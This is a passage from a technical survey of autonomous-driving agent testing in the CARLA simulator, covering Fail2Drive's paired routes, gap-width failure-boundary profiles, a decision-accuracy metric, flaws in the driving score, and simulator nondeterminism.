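| Town | Random starts | Random starts, then SVGD | Spread-out starts, then SVGD (PtoP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town01 | 21.00% | 20.21% | 23.06% |
| Town04 | 15.19% | 15.06% | 18.31% |
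| Town07 | 26.13% | 27.19% | 30.13% |
| Town10 | 17.13% | 16.25% | 19.81% |

PtoP averages 22.8%, compared with 19.9% for random starts. The 3-point gain has a 95% margin of about ±1.4 points if all runs are independent. The evidence for individual towns is weaker. In the paper's paired t-tests, the difference was clear in Town04 (p = 0.004) but not in Town01 (p = 0.28) or Town07 (p = 0.10). In Town10 the p-value is 0.035, but the reported confidence interval includes zero.

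SVGD alone made no difference, with an average of 19.7%. The gain appeared only when PtoP also spread out its starts by picking the one least like earlier ones. Liang and colleagues didn't test this simple rule without SVGD, so it might account for the whole improvement.

Thirty experienced drivers also watched 12 videos and rated how realistic the other vehicles' movements were. The median rating was neutral or better for every video, although one driver complained of constant lane changes. The ratings don't measure whether Apollo could have avoided the violations. In one published case, a cyclist suddenly merges into Apollo's lane, and Apollo brakes sharply but still hits the cyclist. PtoP counts this as a violation without checking whether any driver could have stopped in time.

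## Fail2Drive and failure-boundary profiles: measuring where agents break

The searches described so far return scenarios in which an agent failed, but these scenarios usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which feature caused a failure. Two CARLA projects from 2026 instead change one thing at a time. Fail2Drive compares an agent's driving on matched pairs of routes. Failure-boundary profiles are made by narrowing a gap step by step to find the width at which the agent stops trying to get through and the width at which it starts hitting things. Both projects fix their tests in advance, so neither is an adversarial search.

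### Fail2Drive's paired routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of routes in Town13, averaging 219 metres per route. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scenario or ordinary driving. The other keeps the same road, starting points and traffic but changes one thing, such as replacing a crossing pedestrian with a deer. Agents may not train on the altered scenarios.

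The 17 kinds of alteration fall into four groups:

- **Behaviour:** the agent has to do something that CARLA's training data rarely shows, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following people who walk along the lane.
- **Steering:** the agent has to drive round an unfamiliar obstacle, or round a familiar car parked at an odd angle.
- **Braking:** the reason to slow down looks different. Examples are an animal, a stop sign covered in stickers, and a car that brakes without brake lights.
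- **Distractions:** the agent should carry on as normal past something irrelevant, such as roadworks in the opposite lane or a picture of a child on an advertisement.

Fail2Drive reports each drop relative to the agent's result on the familiar routes. *BLUE* (2026), which tests a language-based driving agent on the benchmark, gives the formula:

change = 100 × (altered − familiar) / familiar

The table shows success rates. Those for TransFuser v6 and BridgeDrive come from *AutoAgent0* (2026), because the original comparison did not include them.

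| Agent | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 (privileged) | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| TransFuser v6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.2% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |
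| Expert (privileged, rules) | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The success rates of the first seven agents fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms and 15 percentage points in absolute terms. The two measures can rank agents differently. For example, UniAD lost fewer points than HiP-AD but had the larger relative drop because it started from a much lower rate.

TransFuser v6 and BridgeDrive succeed on more than 90% of the familiar routes, yet their relative drops are close to the average for the older agents. So agents that drive better in known scenarios are not much less sensitive to the changes. PlanT 2.0 has the largest drop even though it receives the true positions of all objects, so poor perception can't be the only cause.

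The expert is PDM-Lite with added rules for the new scenarios. It succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them are solvable.

### What the agents had learned instead

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four best agents in their original comparison: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They combined driving score and success rate into a harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low:

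HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

By this measure, the four agents lost an average of 53.6% on the behaviour routes, 33.6% on the steering routes, 7.2% on the braking routes and about 4% on the distraction routes.

The steering failures give the clearest evidence of shortcuts. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at ordinary roadworks but 0 when the team removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. Both agents seem to have learned to change lane when they detect a particular object, whether or not anything blocks the road. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox that stood on the centre line but did not block its path.

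The scores overstated the seriousness of some braking failures. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios when textures covered part of the sign. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but it stopped too far before the line, so CARLA recorded an infraction.

The large drop in the behaviour group is harder to interpret. When a wall, a row of trucks or a group of pedestrians occupies the road, the paired "familiar" route contains no special event, so the drop reflects the difficulty of the situation as well as its unfamiliarity. The distraction routes are also often paired with empty ones, but that pairing works well because the correct driving is the same on both.

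On the wall routes, all four agents' scores fell from about 100 to 0. An agent only has to stop and wait 60 seconds for the wall to disappear. Four of the five walls show a full-size picture of a road, which makes them a questionable test for a camera-only agent. But the agents also failed at the fifth wall, which was plain brick, and TransFuser++ has lidar that can measure the distance to any of the walls.

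### Later scores on Fail2Drive

Two later systems add a supervising program to a trained agent without changing the agent's network. *AutoAgent0* checks each planned path against a separate picture of the scene and looks for another manoeuvre if the path seems unsafe. It raised BridgeDrive's success rate on the altered routes from 75.0% to 85.3%.

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rate. Its program combines an agent's output with hand-built driving skills. With BridgeDrive as the agent, it succeeded on 96.5% of routes, averaged over the familiar and altered halves, compared with 85.0% for BridgeDrive alone.

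However, the team revised those skills after studying runs on some of the Fail2Drive routes. An earlier version, frozen before the team began this work, is a better test of how the program handles new situations. It raised the success rate of another agent, AutoMoT, from 64% to 82%, and the final version raised it to 89%, so much of the improvement came before the team used Fail2Drive for development.

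One experiment with AutoAgent0 shows a weakness of success rate as a metric. When the program could reject dangerous paths but had no good way to replace them, collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route. The success rate also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%, because a car that stops safely and stays there fails the route just as a crashed car does.

### Trying a gap and getting through it

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) separate an agent's decision to go from its ability to get through. They group their tests into families that each vary one measured quantity and keep the rest of the scene the same. In their main example, two cars are parked on either side of the road, and the gap between them narrows from 3.64 metres to zero over 12 settings.

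The tested car's body is 1.84 metres wide. Bulat and colleagues add 23 centimetres on each side for the mirrors and a safety margin, so they label a corridor passable if it is at least 2.30 metres wide. Eight settings are passable. In the four blocked settings, the correct action is to stop.

They then estimate two curves for each agent:

- **Commitment** is the probability that the agent attempts the passage.
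- **Competence** is the probability that it gets through without touching anything.

The boundary x* of each curve is the point where the probability crosses one half. When the outcomes are mixed, the team finds it by fitting a logistic curve, where x is the width and β sets how sharply the behaviour changes:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

If an agent fails at every width up to 3.02 metres and succeeds at every width from 3.26 metres, there is no overlap between failures and successes to fit. The boundary is then the midpoint, 3.14 metres, and those two widths are its uncertainty range.

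Each agent drove every setting three times, each time with a different traffic seed, the number that starts the simulator's random choices. The table leaves out PlanT 2.0, whose results differed between its three trained copies.

| Agent | Attempts the corridor from | Passes cleanly from | Stops at blocked widths, out of 12 runs | Mean driving score at blocked widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 |
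| TransFuser v6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 |
| TransFuser++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | any width | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | any width | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 |

TransFuser v6 attempts the corridor at almost exactly the widths it can get through, but it did not attempt it in 8 of its 24 runs at passable widths. SimLingo and BridgeDrive attempt every width, including the one where the parked cars touch, and BridgeDrive pushed a parked car up to 55 metres.

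These agents need different fixes, which the crash rate alone would not show. SimLingo and BridgeDrive need to learn when to stop, while TransFuser v6 could drive less cautiously if its steering became more precise.

The competence boundaries are uncertain. TransFuser v6's boundary has a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.14 metres, which includes the estimates for TransFuser++ and BridgeDrive, so we cannot tell from the corridor results which of the three can pass through the narrowest gap.

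The minimum width an agent can drive through also depends on the objects that form the corridor. In another scenario family, where these are street barriers and a vending machine, SimLingo passed cleanly down to 2.44 metres, the narrowest of any agent, while HiP-AD needed 2.85 metres. Between the parked cars, HiP-AD could pass through a narrower gap than SimLingo.

### When pushing through scores better than stopping

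The earlier criticism of the driving score was that an agent could score higher on long routes by stopping early. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) proposes a normalised version to discourage this, and *PlanT 2.0* uses it for CARLA's long validation routes. The parked-car corridor reveals a different flaw, which also affects short routes.

SimLingo never stopped at a blocked width, yet its average score there was 52.2. The three agents that always stopped, including the expert, averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

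A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the blockage stands 40% of the way along the route. An agent that stops there scores 40, ignoring other penalties. An agent that forces its way past and finishes the route loses points only for the contact:

| Behaviour | Version 2.0 score | Version 2.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the blockage | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Pushes past, one vehicle collision | 60.0 | 58.8 |
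| Pushes past, two vehicle collisions | 36.0 | 41.7 |

Version 2.1 still has this flaw. An agent that pushes past with two collisions even scores higher than one that stops, which was not the case under version 2.0.

Whether forcing a way through raises an agent's score therefore depends on how many collisions CARLA records and how much of the route remains. BridgeDrive never stopped either, but it averaged only 36.1, lower than every agent that did stop. Repeated collisions may explain this, since two collisions limit the score to 36 points under version 2.0.

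### Checking the labels

A wrong label would cause good driving to be recorded as a failure, so Bulat and colleagues check each variant in several ways. A language-model planner first turns a plain-language request into a structured plan. A conventional program then places the objects and measures the result.

The measurements cover the free width, how far an object intrudes into the lane and how closely the ego vehicle has to pass it. The program takes the kerb lines from the map, not from the lane limits in the OpenDRIVE file. It allows an error of 5 millimetres and rejects a variant if objects overlap, lack stable support or leave no connected path through a gap meant to be passable.

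Next, CARLA creates each object, lets it settle under simulated physics and reports where it came to rest. An object fails if it moves more than 10 millimetres. For one family, the team considered 23 roadside objects and rejected nine. Two failed the geometric checks, and the other seven passed them but tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road. A generator that checked only the planned positions would have put those seven into tests.

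Even these checks missed a fault in one variant with a vending machine and two waste bins. The machine fell over as soon as the test placed it, before any car arrived. The team found this in the recordings and removed the variant from the scores.

Moving traffic needs a different check because its gaps depend on what the cars actually do. Two families have the ego vehicle turn left across a stream of oncoming cars. One varies the cars' speed and the other their spacing. For each run, the program measures the time available between cars:

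usable window = median time between arrivals − median time each car occupies the crossing

If a car arrives every 4 seconds and takes 1.2 seconds to clear the crossing, the window is 2.8 seconds. The program reads the recording only until the ego vehicle enters the oncoming lane, so a collision can't change the measurement.

It then compares the window with the time the ego vehicle needs to cross from rest, plus a half-second margin. A longer window is usable. If only a car already moving could cross in time, the window is "conditional" and counts toward neither side of the score. If the window is shorter still, the agent should wait.

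The crossing time assumes an acceleration of 7.04 m/s², the highest the team recorded. At that rate a car would reach 100 km/h in about 4 seconds, so a cautious driver might reasonably skip some of the gaps counted as usable.

This check also exposed a faulty variant, which the team excluded. Its cars started only 0.45 seconds apart, so they hit one another before the ego vehicle reached the junction.

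### Decision accuracy

With a label on every variant, Bulat and colleagues can score each run as a right or wrong decision. Decision accuracy averages the results on the two kinds of variant:

DA = ½ × [P(clean pass | passable) + P(stop | blocked)]

For traffic, "passable" means the gap is usable and "blocked" means the agent should wait. An agent that attempts a passable gap and hits something gets no credit.

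The expert's results in the parked-car corridor give an example. It stopped in all 12 blocked runs, and its published scores imply that it passed cleanly in 12 of the 24 passable ones:

DA = ½ × (12/24 + 12/12) = 0.75

It scored 0.79 and 0.68 in the two oncoming-traffic families, so its average over the three families is 0.74. The average excludes the other four CARLA families because they contain no variant where the agent should stop.

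| Agent | Driving score | Decision accuracy | 95% interval | Waits at too-short traffic gaps, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 79.8 | 0.74 | 0.67–0.81 | 13 |
| TransFuser v6 | 75.5 | 0.60 | 0.53–0.68 | 6 |
| PlanT 2.0 (best copy) | 72.6 | 0.56 | 0.50–0.61 | 0 |
| TransFuser++ | 59.5 | 0.49 | 0.41–0.57 | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 | 0.39–0.49 | 0 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 | 0.19–0.36 | 0 |
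| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 | 0.18–0.35 | 3 |

BridgeDrive did slightly better than TransFuser v6 on Fail2Drive's altered routes but far worse here. The driving score does not reflect this problem, since BridgeDrive scores 12 points higher than TransFuser++, which stopped at every blocked corridor.

Oncoming traffic was the hardest test. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD nearly always stopped between the parked cars when they should have, but neither ever waited for a longer gap in traffic. Being able to stop for a stationary obstacle apparently doesn't mean an agent can judge when moving cars will arrive. Even the expert waited at fewer than half of the short gaps.

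Decision accuracy also has a weakness, because a car that never moves scores 0.50, higher than four of the six learned agents in the table. Readers therefore need to look at the two halves of the formula separately.

A higher average can hide a new failure, as a test with a warehouse robot in another simulator shows. After Bulat and colleagues retrained the robot's whole network, its average rose from 0.34 to 0.50, and it passed every passable gap without contact. But on a layout kept out of the training, the robot went from stopping at blocked gaps in all 15 runs to stopping in none. The same could happen to a driving agent retrained on successful escapes, so the retraining data may also need scenes where the right action is to stop.

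The labels also depend on the chosen safety margins. One PlanT 2.0 copy drove through a 2.07-metre corridor three times without contact, although that width counts as blocked under the 2.30-metre rule. The team excluded those runs from decision accuracy. They also recalculated the scores with that width counted as passable, and separately with traffic margins from 0 to 1 second. The expert always ranked first, scoring 0.70 to 0.83, and TransFuser v6 always ranked second, scoring 0.58 to 0.64. BridgeDrive and SimLingo always ranked lowest, never scoring above 0.33. The agents in the middle changed places, so their order means little.

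### A passable gap that the expert could not pass

In another family, a vending machine extends 0.49 to 0.68 metres into the lane. At least 2.32 metres of road remain free, so every variant is passable. The expert touched the machine in all 36 runs, as did TransFuser v6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo.

However, HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs and TransFuser++ in 8, which means many of these scenarios were solvable. An expert filter like KING's would have discarded the whole family.

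The expert fails because it avoids obstacles with a scripted sideways shift, which evidently leaves too little room here. TransFuser v6 and BridgeDrive learned from this kind of expert, so they may have learned the same fault. The team did not run the expert in a scenario family with street barriers because it does not treat the barriers as obstacles.

Measured width does not fully prove that a scenario is solvable either. HiP-AD's competence boundary was at an intrusion of 0.60 metres, and it usually failed beyond that. At the deepest settings, the measured width is the main evidence that the scenario is solvable, and it exceeds the 2.30-metre limit by only 2 centimetres. Still, the machine does not move, so an agent has time to stop instead of steering past it, as TransFuser++ did in 25 runs.

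The driving score was again higher for making contact than for being cautious. The expert averaged 63.5 in this family and TransFuser++ averaged 50.8, although only TransFuser++ ever passed the machine cleanly.

### The same test with two results

Bulat and colleagues ran one variant five times with the same traffic seed, including twice with an identical command. This produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine moved the cars differently.

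The lower score is almost exactly 0.60 times the higher one, and 0.60 is the version 2.0 penalty for hitting a vehicle. The lower-scoring outcome therefore probably included one more vehicle collision. Each would count as one failed run, but they would affect an average of driving scores very differently.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, found the same pattern in an older version of CARLA. They sent cars and pedestrians along fixed paths at a junction and repeated each of six tests 1,000 times. Without a collision, the paths deviated from their average by at most 7 centimetres. After a car hit a pedestrian, the deviation reached 59 centimetres.

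A heavy load on the computer also made the results less repeatable. When Chance and colleagues kept the load at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision, all deviations stayed under 1 centimetre. They advise testers to end a run at the first collision, which would also prevent later collisions from adding to a search's reward.

Their cars followed fixed paths, with no neural network in control. A learned agent reacts to what it sees, so a difference of a few centimetres could change its decision. Rare differences are also easy to miss. In an early trial by the same team, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, but the other three differed by more than 10 centimetres.

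This affects how testers should count failures. Suppose a search tries 1,000 scenarios once each, and the agent has a 10% chance of crashing in every one. The search will report about 100 crash scenarios, but rerunning those 100 will produce only about 10 crashes. All 1,000 scenarios were equally dangerous, so the 100 reported ones don't reveal special weaknesses in the agent. Rerunning each reported failure several times would show which ones happen consistently.

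The boundary profiles use only three runs per setting, so an agent that passes cleanly all three times could still have a true success rate as low as 44%, at the 95% confidence level. Fitting one curve across all the widths helps, because runs at neighbouring widths add information. Running all seven agents already takes about 220 hours on a single graphics processor, so extra runs are best done close to the boundary, where the outcome is least certain.
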